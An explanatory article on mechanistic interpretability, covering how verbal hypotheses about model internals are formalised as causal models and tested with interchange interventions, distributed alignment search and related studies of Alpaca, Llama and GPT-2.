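# Turning informal hypotheses about model cognition into testable formal algorithms

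## What it means for a network to carry out an algorithm

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that represent the input, and each layer of units multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before. The final numbers represent the answer, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a text. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers, which are called weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it and still not know how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, ideally with a short algorithm that a person could follow.

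Researchers often begin with a verbal hypothesis about how the network produces some behaviour, such as "it compares the price with the lower limit first". Nobody can test this hypothesis as it stands, because "compares" could mean many things and the sentence doesn't specify where in the network to look. Researchers therefore rewrite it as a high-level model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each may take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. They add a mapping, which states which activations (the numbers that the units take on a given input) carry which variable. Several high-level models may pass the same tests, the variables may be too coarse or too fine, and the right hypothesis may be one that nobody thought to write down. The method also raises an older question from the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a physical system to carry out one algorithm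 rather than another.

### Outputs, information and algorithms

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" For offsets of up to a year, it gets 82% of the month questions right, which is a claim about outputs. Its activations also arrange the months in a circle, which is a claim about information, since the cyclic order can be read from them. Neither claim establishes the algorithm. The network might start at August and move six places round the circle, but a network that computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 into February would give the same answers and could hold the same circle.

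To tell these apart, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the network tended to output 14. Questions with the sums 3 and 15, both meaning March, led to different numbers. Over 60% of the transfers gave the predicted sum, counting cases where the network output 114 instead of 14, and none gave a month. Moving around a circle of twelve positions would not have produced a 14. So the circle exists, but the network does not use it to add, at least in the majority of cases that the transfers account for.

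A network's outputs alone cannot show which algorithm it is running. They can rule out any algorithm that gives different outputs, but they cannot distinguish between algorithms that agree on every input.

Researchers usually look for information inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit with the full sum affects the output.

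The hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third fails an intervention test, even though a probe reads *i* + *j* perfectly from its unit. If the hypothesis were true, running the network on (1, 2, 3) and overwriting the *i* + *j* unit with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

The same gap appears in trained networks. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B has to infer how expert its partner is. A probe recovered the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 0.79 accuracy (chance was 0.25). Yet inserting the activation difference between an expert and a less expert partner at that layer produced only 1% of its full effect on a readout at the last layer. Inserting it at layer 40 or later produced over 90% of the effect, although the probe was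 near chance by then. They used only 28 synthetic dialogues, and the readout is itself a probe, so the exact layers deserve little weight. A check that used no probe placed the transition in the same region.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect a network's output. In the last layers of a vision network that counts objects, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, yet replacing their activations changed the network's answer.

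### Interventions and the consistency condition

A claim that a network carries out an algorithm implies what would happen if its intermediate values were changed. For example, if the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, changing the intermediate sum to 9 should make the answer 9 plus the third number. Observing ordinary runs cannot test this, because the inputs determine the intermediate sum. The test requires changing the sum while keeping the inputs fixed. Neuroscientists can rarely do this precisely in a brain, but in a neural network it takes a few lines of code.

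The theory that makes this precise treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its "parent" variables. A Python program fits this description, and so does a neural network, whose variables are its units and whose mechanisms are weighted sums. An intervention holds one or more variables at chosen values by replacing their mechanisms with constants, while everything downstream is recomputed.

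In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the values of some units, then runs the network on a base input with those units held at the recorded values. Many papers call this activation patching. Its advantage is that the network produces each set of swapped values on some input, though their combination with the rest of the base run may be new.

A mapping connects the two levels by assigning to each high-level variable a group of units and a function from the activations of those units to the values of the variable. Some units may correspond to no variable. The way people use the network fixes the mapping for inputs and outputs, but the mapping for the variables in between is part of the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for the function once someone has picked the group of units. The function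 maps the activations that an input produces in the group to the value that the high-level model computes for the variable on the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different high-level values, the hypothesis has failed for that group before any intervention.

With these pieces Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state what it means for the two levels to agree:

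$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network (the low-level model), $H$ is the high-level model, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $L_i$ is the network under that intervention, and Run gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the high-level model, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. For every intervention that $\omega$ covers, running the network under the intervention and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention first and running the high-level model under it.

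When the condition holds, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not specify where in the network each variable is located. The stricter notion of constructive abstraction does, because it requires a separate group of units for each high-level variable.

Large networks seldom satisfy the condition in every case, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network and the high-level model give the same output, as a purely behavioural test does.

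The score compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. The score also depends on the choice of input pairs. If a swap should leave the answer unchanged, a network can pass simply because the swapped units have no effect. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore computed success rates on the pairs where the swap should change the answer. They tested BERT, an older language model, on a task that required comparing two sentences. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location they tried, while interchange interventions singled out only a few.

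### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists study abstract reasoning using a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The obvious verbal hypothesis is that a successful subject checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

The high-level model has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three further variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ is defined the same way for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The answer $C$ is 1, meaning "yes", if $B_1 = B_2$.

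Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements this model. It uses the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. On inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, the first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

At most one unit in each half is above zero, so $h_1 + h_2$ is the gap between the first two numbers; call it $d_1$. Likewise $h_3 + h_4$ is the gap $d_2$ between the last two. The second hidden layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output unit adds these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies ReLU again:

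$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big)$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". If both pairs are equal, both gaps are 0 and $y = 0$. If only one pair is equal, the other gap $d$ leaves $0.01d$, which is positive. If neither is equal, the subtracted terms are normally larger than the difference between the gaps, so ReLU returns 0.

The mapping assigns $B_1$ to the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ and gives it the value 1 when they are equal, which happens only when both are 0. It does the same for $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$. The second hidden layer does not correspond to any variable.

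With (1, 1, 2, 3) as the base input and (1, 2, 5, 5) as the source, we hold $h_1$ and $h_2$ at their source values during the base run.

| | Base | Source | Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 5, 5) | (1, 1, 2, 3) |
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
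| Output $y$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| $B_1$, $B_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| High-level answer $C$ | no | no | yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but the swap produces a "yes". The high-level model predicts this, because the pairs count as alike when $B_1$ is set to "different" and $B_2$ is already "different". The new answer is wrong for the base input, since 1 and 1 are equal and 2 and 3 are not. On the account of representation that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The wrong answer results from such a misrepresentation, since after the swap $h_1$ and $h_2$ indicate a difference that the input does not have.

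An incorrect mapping fails on the same pair. Suppose we assign $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone. That unit is 0 in both runs, so the swap has no effect and the network still outputs "no", while the high-level model predicts "yes". Here the algorithm is right and the mapping is wrong, but the failed test doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

Whether this network compares pairs also depends on the range of inputs, since the claim is true for small numbers but false for some large ones. The original high-level model takes only zeros and ones. With whole numbers, the match is exact as long as neither gap is more than 199 times the other, leaving aside gaps of zero. On (0, 200, 0, 1), the gaps are 200 and 1, the output is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly answers "no".

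In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues check a larger version of this network by testing every case. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. Interventions that set $B_1$ and $B_2$ from two separate sources alone number 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441. Nobody can run every case for a language model, so a published IIA is an estimate from a sample.

### Variables that no single unit carries

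The network above was built by hand with its variables in neat groups of units, an arrangement that training rarely produces. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes "*p* and *q*", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden units hold the point (*p*, *q*) rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two variables. The network outputs "true" if the sum of the units exceeds 1.8. The units' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1).

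If the first unit carried *p*, then moving its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to "true". The sum is only 1.54, and the answer stays "false". However, rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees recovers *p* and *q* as separate coordinates. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the (1, 1) run and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to "true", as predicted. The network does represent and use *p*, but along a direction that doesn't line up with either unit.

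Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, looks for such directions automatically. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps a chosen number of these coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the swapped subspace, the network continues from $h_b + R(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$. For each pair of inputs, the high-level model supplies the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks) then changes the rotation, which starts out arbitrary, to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to these targets. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so training changes only the mapping between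 them.

On a network that had learned the two-pairs task from examples, DAS found a mapping for $B_1$ and $B_2$ with an IIA of 1.00. The best mapping onto whole units found by brute-force search reached 0.60, and the unit-aligned mapping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These scores come from the same data that trained the rotation. Even so, a rival high-level model, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed at about 0.5, which is chance. The restriction to rotations matters because any network matches any algorithm if arbitrary non-linear mappings are allowed, a result that *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites from earlier work.

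### Two orders of work

The methods described so far involve choosing a candidate algorithm and then looking for it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this order "what-then-where" and contrasts it with "where-then-what", in which researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that reproduces the behaviour by itself. They score it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They then ask what each component computes and combine the answers into an algorithm.

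A low circuit error shows that a smaller network produces the same outputs, but not how it computes them. Interpreting the circuit usually combines data analysis with human judgement, for instance by collecting the inputs on which a component is most active. Méloux and colleagues therefore require an interpretation to pass a consistency test much like the equation above: computing a step in the circuit and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then computing the step in the algorithm. Several incompatible explanations can still pass such tests, as happened in networks small enough to search completely, whether the search began with the circuit or with the algorithm.

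Projects often use both approaches. Feucht and colleagues began with candidate variables for the month question (the starting month, the offset and the answer) and used DAS to find where the network combines the first two into the third. This pointed to layer 18. They then searched that layer for the units responsible and found 28 neurons that do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

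Researchers who start from the algorithm can predict the result of each intervention before running it, but someone must first supply the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues knew of no systematic method for choosing which candidates to test; researchers had been writing a few by hand.

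## From a sentence to variables and mechanisms

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that researchers usually write their candidate algorithms from what they already know about the task. A test can only be as informative as the algorithm being tested, and the sentence they started from usually leaves much of that algorithm unspecified.

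### Decisions that the sentence leaves open

Suppose a language model has to answer "yes" if a price lies between two limits and "no" otherwise, and a researcher suspects that "it compares the price with the lower limit first". Here "compares" could mean a check that comes out true or false, or a subtraction that gives a difference, such as 3 dollars above the limit. These readings lead to two algorithms, in which $x$ is the price, $l$ is the lower limit and $u$ is the upper limit.

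| Decision | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Task and inputs | Prices up to 9.99, limits 2.50 to 7.50 apart | The same |
| Variable | $L$: whether the price reaches the lower limit | $D$: how far the price is above the lower limit |
| Possible values | True or false | Any amount from −7.49 to 9.99 |
| Rule for the variable | $L$ is true if $x \ge l$ | $D = x - l$ |
| Rule for the answer | "Yes" if $L$ is true and $x \le u$ | "Yes" if $0 \le D \le u - l$ |
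| What the answer depends on | $L$, $x$ and $u$ | $D$, $l$ and $u$ |
| What is irrelevant | The lower limit, once $L$ is fixed | The price, once $D$ is fixed |
| A result that would refute it | Moving "true" into a run where $L$ is already true changes the answer | Moving in a $D$ larger than $u - l$ leaves a "yes" in place |

The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, because $x \le u$ and $x - l \le u - l$ are the same condition, but they can predict different results when a value from one run is put into another. For example, a base input could have limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 3.00, and a source input could have limits of 1.00 and 8.00 and a price of 7.00. The answer to both is "yes". $L$ is true in both, so the first reader expects no change when its value moves from the source run to the base run. The second reader's $D$ is 6.00 in the source run, but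 the base limits are only 5.00 apart, so putting 6.00 into the base run should change the answer to "no".

Much of an algorithm's content is in the dependencies it leaves out. In the first reader's version, the lower limit affects the answer only through $L$. This version therefore predicts, as the original sentence does not, that the answer will stay the same if an experimenter changes the lower limit while holding $L$ fixed. Any change in the answer would count against the claim.

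Neither algorithm keeps the order implied by the word "first". A causal model represents which variables depend on which, and in both versions neither check depends on the other. An ordinary program could stop as soon as it found that the price was below the lower limit, but a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) runs the same layers whatever the price. A reader who wants to keep "first" could add to the mapping the claim that the network computes $L$ at an earlier layer than the result of the upper-limit check, but that claim would need a separate test.

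An algorithm is easier to confirm on a restricted set of inputs, but it is also less useful. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes hypotheses that combine algorithms, using different variables on different inputs and no intermediate variables on some. The strength of such a hypothesis is the number of inputs for which it has intermediate variables. An algorithm without any is trivially faithful because there is nothing inside it to intervene on. The combined algorithms gave stronger hypotheses than the single ones at every level of faithfulness in experiments on arithmetic and Boolean logic with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

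### Four algorithms for one price check

The price task comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. Until then, researchers had applied the method only to small networks trained for one task. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, and then gave a price. Wu and colleagues drew all three amounts at random from 0.00 to 9.99 and kept the gap between the two limits from 2.50 to 7.50, because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. To find a suitable task, they tried several open models of the time on mathematics, logic and code, and mostly struggled to find anything with intermediate steps that the models could do well.

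They wrote down four algorithms:

- The left-boundary algorithm has one true-or-false variable, $L$, which is true if $x > l$. It gives "yes" if $L$ is true and $x < u$.
- The left-and-right-boundary algorithm adds a second variable, $R$, which is true if $x < u$. It gives "yes" if both are true.
- The midpoint-distance algorithm computes $m = (l + u)/2$. It gives "yes" if $|x - m| \le (u - l)/2$, so the price may be no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the limits.
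- The bracket-identity algorithm holds both limits together as one variable, the bracket $(l, u)$. It gives "yes" if the price lies inside.

With limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, all four give "no". In the first, $L$ is false. In the second, $L$ is false and $R$ is true. In the third, the price is 3.50 away from the midpoint of 5.00, which is more than the 2.50 allowed. In the fourth, 1.50 lies outside the bracket.

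Wu and colleagues describe all four algorithms as perfect solutions to the task, but as worded, the algorithms give different answers for a price exactly equal to a limit. "Higher than the lower bound" excludes that price, while the midpoint rule's $\le$ includes it. Such prices are rare and the difference hardly matters here, but nobody would notice it without writing the rules out.

The algorithms give the same ordinary answers, so we need swaps to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues use the input above as an example base and pair it with a source that has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer to the source is also "no", this time because the price is too high. The table shows what each algorithm predicts when its own variable takes the source value and everything else stays as in the base.

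| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Base value | Source value | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | $L$ | False | True | Yes: $L$ is true and 1.50 < 7.50 |
| Left and right boundary | $L$ | False | True | Yes: $L$ is true and $R$ was already true |
| Midpoint distance | $m$ | 5.00 | 6.00 | No: the price is 4.50 from the midpoint, with 2.50 allowed |
| Bracket identity | $(l, u)$ | (2.50, 7.50) | (3.50, 8.50) | No: 1.50 is outside the bracket |

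Only the boundary algorithms predict a "yes", which is the wrong answer for both the base and the source. A different pair of inputs separates the other two algorithms. In this pair, the base has limits of 4.00 and 7.00 and a price of 2.50, and the source has limits of 1.00 and 8.00. Replacing the base's midpoint with the source's gives 4.50, but the allowed distance is still the base's 1.50, so the price of 2.50 is still too far away and the answer stays "no". Replacing the whole bracket puts 2.50 inside it, and the answer becomes "yes".

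Swapping $L$ cannot distinguish the two boundary algorithms, because both then check the base price against the base's upper limit. They aren't really competing hypotheses, since the second contains the first and adds a claim about $R$. Testing that claim requires further swaps. For example, with limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 9.50, replacing the false $R$ with a true one should produce a "yes". The left-boundary algorithm has no variable $R$, so it makes no prediction about this swap.

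### Searching for the variables in Alpaca

To look for these variables Wu and colleagues used DAS, the method that learns which directions in the activations carry a variable. In its original form someone has to choose beforehand how many of the rotated coordinates to swap, and each position in Alpaca has 4,096 of them. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns this number as well. It gives coordinate $k$ a weight

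$$M_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the edges of the block of coordinates assigned to the variable. At first $\beta$ is large, and each swap blends source and base values. As training goes on $\beta$ shrinks, until the swap either replaces a coordinate completely or leaves it alone. Where the search succeeded, a variable took up 5–10% of the coordinates.

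The search covered seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and the positions from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, plus one control position. For each algorithm, the main result is the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at any of these places across three training runs. The left-boundary algorithm reached 0.90, the left-and-right-boundary algorithm 0.86, bracket identity 0.72, and midpoint distance 0.70.

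The four algorithms' scores have different baselines. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the boundary algorithms still score about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60, because the swaps flip the answer at different rates. The boundary algorithms therefore gain 0.36 to 0.40 over their baseline and the others only 0.10 to 0.12, a clearer difference than in the raw scores. The ceiling is also below 1.00, because Alpaca gets 15% of ordinary questions wrong and an algorithm that always answers correctly, as all four do, can't account for those errors. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, the left-and-right-boundary algorithm still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly missed the right answer.

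A method with 16.8 million adjustable numbers in its rotation might find a pattern in almost anything. Wu and colleagues checked this by running the search on an untrained network of the same design. It scored up to 0.69 in the first layer, about what a classifier gets by always giving the most frequent answer (0.66), and that score dropped to 0 when they changed the conditions. In Alpaca, by contrast, a rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 (0.94 and 0.95), as one would expect if the variable records only whether the price passed the check. The score was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

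The evidence for a boundary check is therefore good, but the evidence against the losing algorithms is weaker than the scores suggest. Each algorithm had its own search, with its own targets, so the four scores come from swaps of different activations. A high score for $L$ in one place doesn't rule out a midpoint in another. The search also began at the price, which comes after the limits in the prompt, and Alpaca could have held the two limits as a single item at those earlier positions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a variable doesn't prove it is missing, and that they could test only the algorithms they thought of, which didn't include the second reader's $D$.

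### What later studies did with the comparison

Alpaca is long out of date, but other researchers still use the task and the method. The two-boundary algorithm was written to explain answers on familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues took it as established and used it to predict when a language model would answer the price question correctly under unfamiliar conditions, such as a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. For a new question, they record the activations that carry the algorithm's key variables and insert them into runs on questions that the network is known to answer correctly. If these runs then give the network's own answer to the new question, the variables are probably having their usual effect and the answer is probably right. Across five tasks, the average score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 13.84% higher than with earlier methods.

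The boundary algorithms treat "is the price above the limit?" as a single step. Two papers from 2026 study how language models make such comparisons, and both find more structure than that. To decide whether 3 metres is longer than 250 centimetres, a network could convert both lengths to one scale and compare 300 with 250. It could also compute two differences, one between the numbers and one between the units, and combine them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested both ideas with DAS on the language model Qwen3-4B-Base. The version with separate differences had the highest IIA at every layer reported. The single-scale version and two others did consistently worse but still better than chance, so the network seems to represent their quantities to some extent too.

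For plain numbers, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a mechanism in which individual neurons first make local comparisons, each covering only certain ranges or combinations of numbers. At the level of individual neurons, this looks like neither reader's algorithm. A formal $L$ could still be correct as a summary of what the neurons achieve together, but it would be wrong as a description of a single operation that handles every pair of numbers.

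*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found a further problem with the swaps. The activations that DAS produces during a swap fell outside the usual spread of those the network produces by itself. A network may therefore give the predicted answer from a state that it would never reach on a real input, and a high IIA is then weaker evidence of how it normally works.

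### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades over how to turn verbal theories into models, and their examples apply well to hypotheses about model cognition. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, start with a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The two pizzas have a total area of 2 × π × 6² = 226 square inches, and the single one has π × 9² = 254, so the offer is a bad deal for a customer who wants the most food. When someone posted this on Twitter, many people didn't believe it. They presumably knew the formula for the area of a circle but had compared the number of pizzas. Guest and Martin advise running the model as well as writing it down, because people can agree on a formula and still do a different calculation in their heads.

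They separate the verbal description, the specification (such as an equation) and the implementation in code. Their own specification multiplied the number of pizzas in an order by the area of one pizza. While writing the code, they noticed that this fails for an order with one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza, so they changed the equation to add up the area of each pizza. The verbal description stayed the same because it was compatible with both equations. Other specifications could reverse the answer. For example, a customer who mainly likes the crust would do better with the two small pizzas, which have a combined edge of about 75 inches, than with the large one, which has only 57.

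A specification also helps to separate the theory's own assumptions from auxiliary ones needed to get the program running. In the price task, whether a price equal to the limit counts as "between" is auxiliary. Whether the network stores a truth value or a difference is part of the theory, so a test that distinguishes the two provides evidence about the original idea.

One phrase in an informal hypothesis can have several formal definitions that predict different behavior. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) begin with the idea that an animal looking for food visits sites in an order that gives a "good trade-off" between food and travel. They formalize this as collecting at least as many units of food as the trip takes in units of travel, and then list other options: the most food for a limited amount of travel, the least travel for a required amount of food, or the largest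 difference between the two. Suppose routes A, B and C yield 10, 14 and 6 units of food and take 6, 11 and 3 units of travel. All three satisfy the first definition. With a travel limit of 12, the second definition selects B. If the animal needs at least 5 units of food, the third selects C. The fourth selects A, which has a difference of 4.

The formal version also reveals a difficulty that is hard to see in the phrase. As van Rooij and Baggio point out, their foraging function is as hard to compute as the travelling-salesperson problem. Every known exact method for that problem takes time that grows exponentially with the number of sites, so no animal could compute the function for a long list of sites. One remedy is to restrict the theory to five sites or fewer, which yields a prediction about when performance should break down. This restriction on inputs is based on an argument about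 what is feasible, whereas Wu and colleagues chose their inputs by finding out where Alpaca made too many errors.

Even a precise function doesn't determine an algorithm. In an older example that van Rooij and Baggio repeat, one system multiplies with the method taught in school and another by repeated addition. Both compute the same products, but the second takes twice as long for 24 × *N* as for 12 × *N*. Psychologists have to infer the algorithm from such side effects because they can't replace a partial sum during the computation.

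Vague theories also tend to survive failed tests. For example, someone might use the theory that abstract concepts rest on bodily sensations to predict that holding a hot drink makes other people seem friendlier. If the experiment fails, the theory's defenders can say that warmth was the wrong sensation or friendliness the wrong judgement, because the theory motivated the experiment without implying its result. Similarly, a researcher who fails to find a variable in a network can move on to another layer, another position or a larger subspace. The failure counts against the hypothesis only if the researcher said in advance where the variable should be, or at least how far the search would extend.

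### A trial with language models as translators

If a sentence can be translated into several algorithms, two people working independently may well produce different ones. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM...*, ran a randomized trial called SPECFORM to test this with language models instead of people. The trial used five short accounts based on psychological theories, such as how people trace a memory to its source or gather evidence until they reach a decision. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, each turned one account at a time into a program.

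The main question was whether the format of the account matters. In one format, the model received ordinary conditional sentences of the form "with this held constant, if we change that, then such a response follows". In the other, the same phrases appeared on separate lines labelled "HOLD FIXED", "INTERVENE" and "REQUIRED DIRECTION". Each of the 16 blocks included both formats, both models and all five accounts, for a total of 320 calls. Every call had to return 11 equations, each with a constant and six terms from a list of 823, so that a computer could compare the programs without a person or another model judging them.

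Panossian ran each program, changed its inputs and recorded how its 11 outputs moved. The first stage changed one input at a time and the second changed two together, both using the same 320 programs. Panossian then tested whether one model's program for an account was closer to the other model's program for the same account than to the other model's programs for the other four. The four results, from two stages with two ways of scaling the responses, ranged from 0.469 to 0.523. Chance is 0.5 and the threshold set in advance was 0.80, so one model's program for an account did not help identify the other model's program for it.

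The labelled format also failed to meet the criteria that Panossian had registered before the trial. Of 108 evaluations, 19 passed, and support required all of them. A second measure looked directly at the distance between the two models' programs for the same account:

$$M = \frac{2\,(d_{\text{prose}} - d_{\text{labelled}})}{d_{\text{prose}} + d_{\text{labelled}}}$$

A positive $M$ means that the labels brought the programs closer together, and the trial required at least 0.15. With one input changed at a time, $M$ was 0.03 on the raw responses and −0.04 on their ranks, neither distinguishable from zero. With two inputs changed together, it was 0.52 on the raw responses ($p$ = 0.001) and 0.07 on the ranks ($p$ = 0.03). In a single block, an $M$ of 0.52 would correspond to a distance about 41% smaller, and 0.07 to about 7% smaller. Panossian had not set a rule beforehand for deciding which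 scale gives the right effect size, so the labels may have helped somewhat with interactions between inputs, or hardly at all.

Ambiguity in the theories can't explain all of the near-chance matching. For each output measured, between 68% and 96% of the responses were exactly zero, and programs that barely respond are hard to tell apart. The trial also had no positive control, such as an account specified so fully that the models should agree on it, so nobody knows how much agreement the measure could have detected. Only 2 of the 25 propositions in the accounts come directly from the psychological literature. Panossian wrote the other 23 to make the theories executable or to distinguish them from one another.

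The trial is also only indirectly relevant to interpretability. It used psychological theories, two models from one company and one contrast between formats, and it measured whether the translators agreed, not whether either was right. Both formats contained the same propositions word for word, so the labels made the structure easier to see but didn't resolve anything the prose had left open. The models still had to choose the terms and coefficients of every equation in both conditions, and the trial didn't test accounts that specified more of them.

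## Making words such as "plan", "search" and "believe" testable

The claim "the model plans ahead" has many plausible readings, because people use the word "plan" for different things. Someone who packs an umbrella in the morning and someone who works out a chess combination are both planning. Each sense of the word leads to a different formal claim about a network, with its own test, and the same network can pass one test and fail another.

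### Preparing for later tokens

A language model outputs text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Attention, a part of the transformer, lets later positions use the activations computed at earlier ones. Probes can predict later tokens from these activations to some extent, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. One is "pre-caching", in which the network computes something now only because it will be useful later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever is useful for the present token also happens to help with later ones.

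The two explanations differ in what they imply about training. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as used at position $i$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the gradient

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Only the terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching, because they change the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine trained the network without these terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it became, which they call the "myopia gap". A large gap would refute the breadcrumbs hypothesis for that kind of network and data, while a gap of zero would refute the claim that the network needs pre-caching.

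The first experiment used a task that should require planning ahead. At each position the network receives a random number $x$, and the right answer is either $x$ itself or the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. Computing the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but it saves work later. When the sum was the right answer 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

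On ordinary text the gap was small. GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use any information from earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context with no training pressure to prepare for later tokens. The gap grew with size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it may not be small in current models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation in a newer model, Google's Gemma 2. The features that qualified as pre-cached contributed less to predicting tokens a few places ahead than the other features did.

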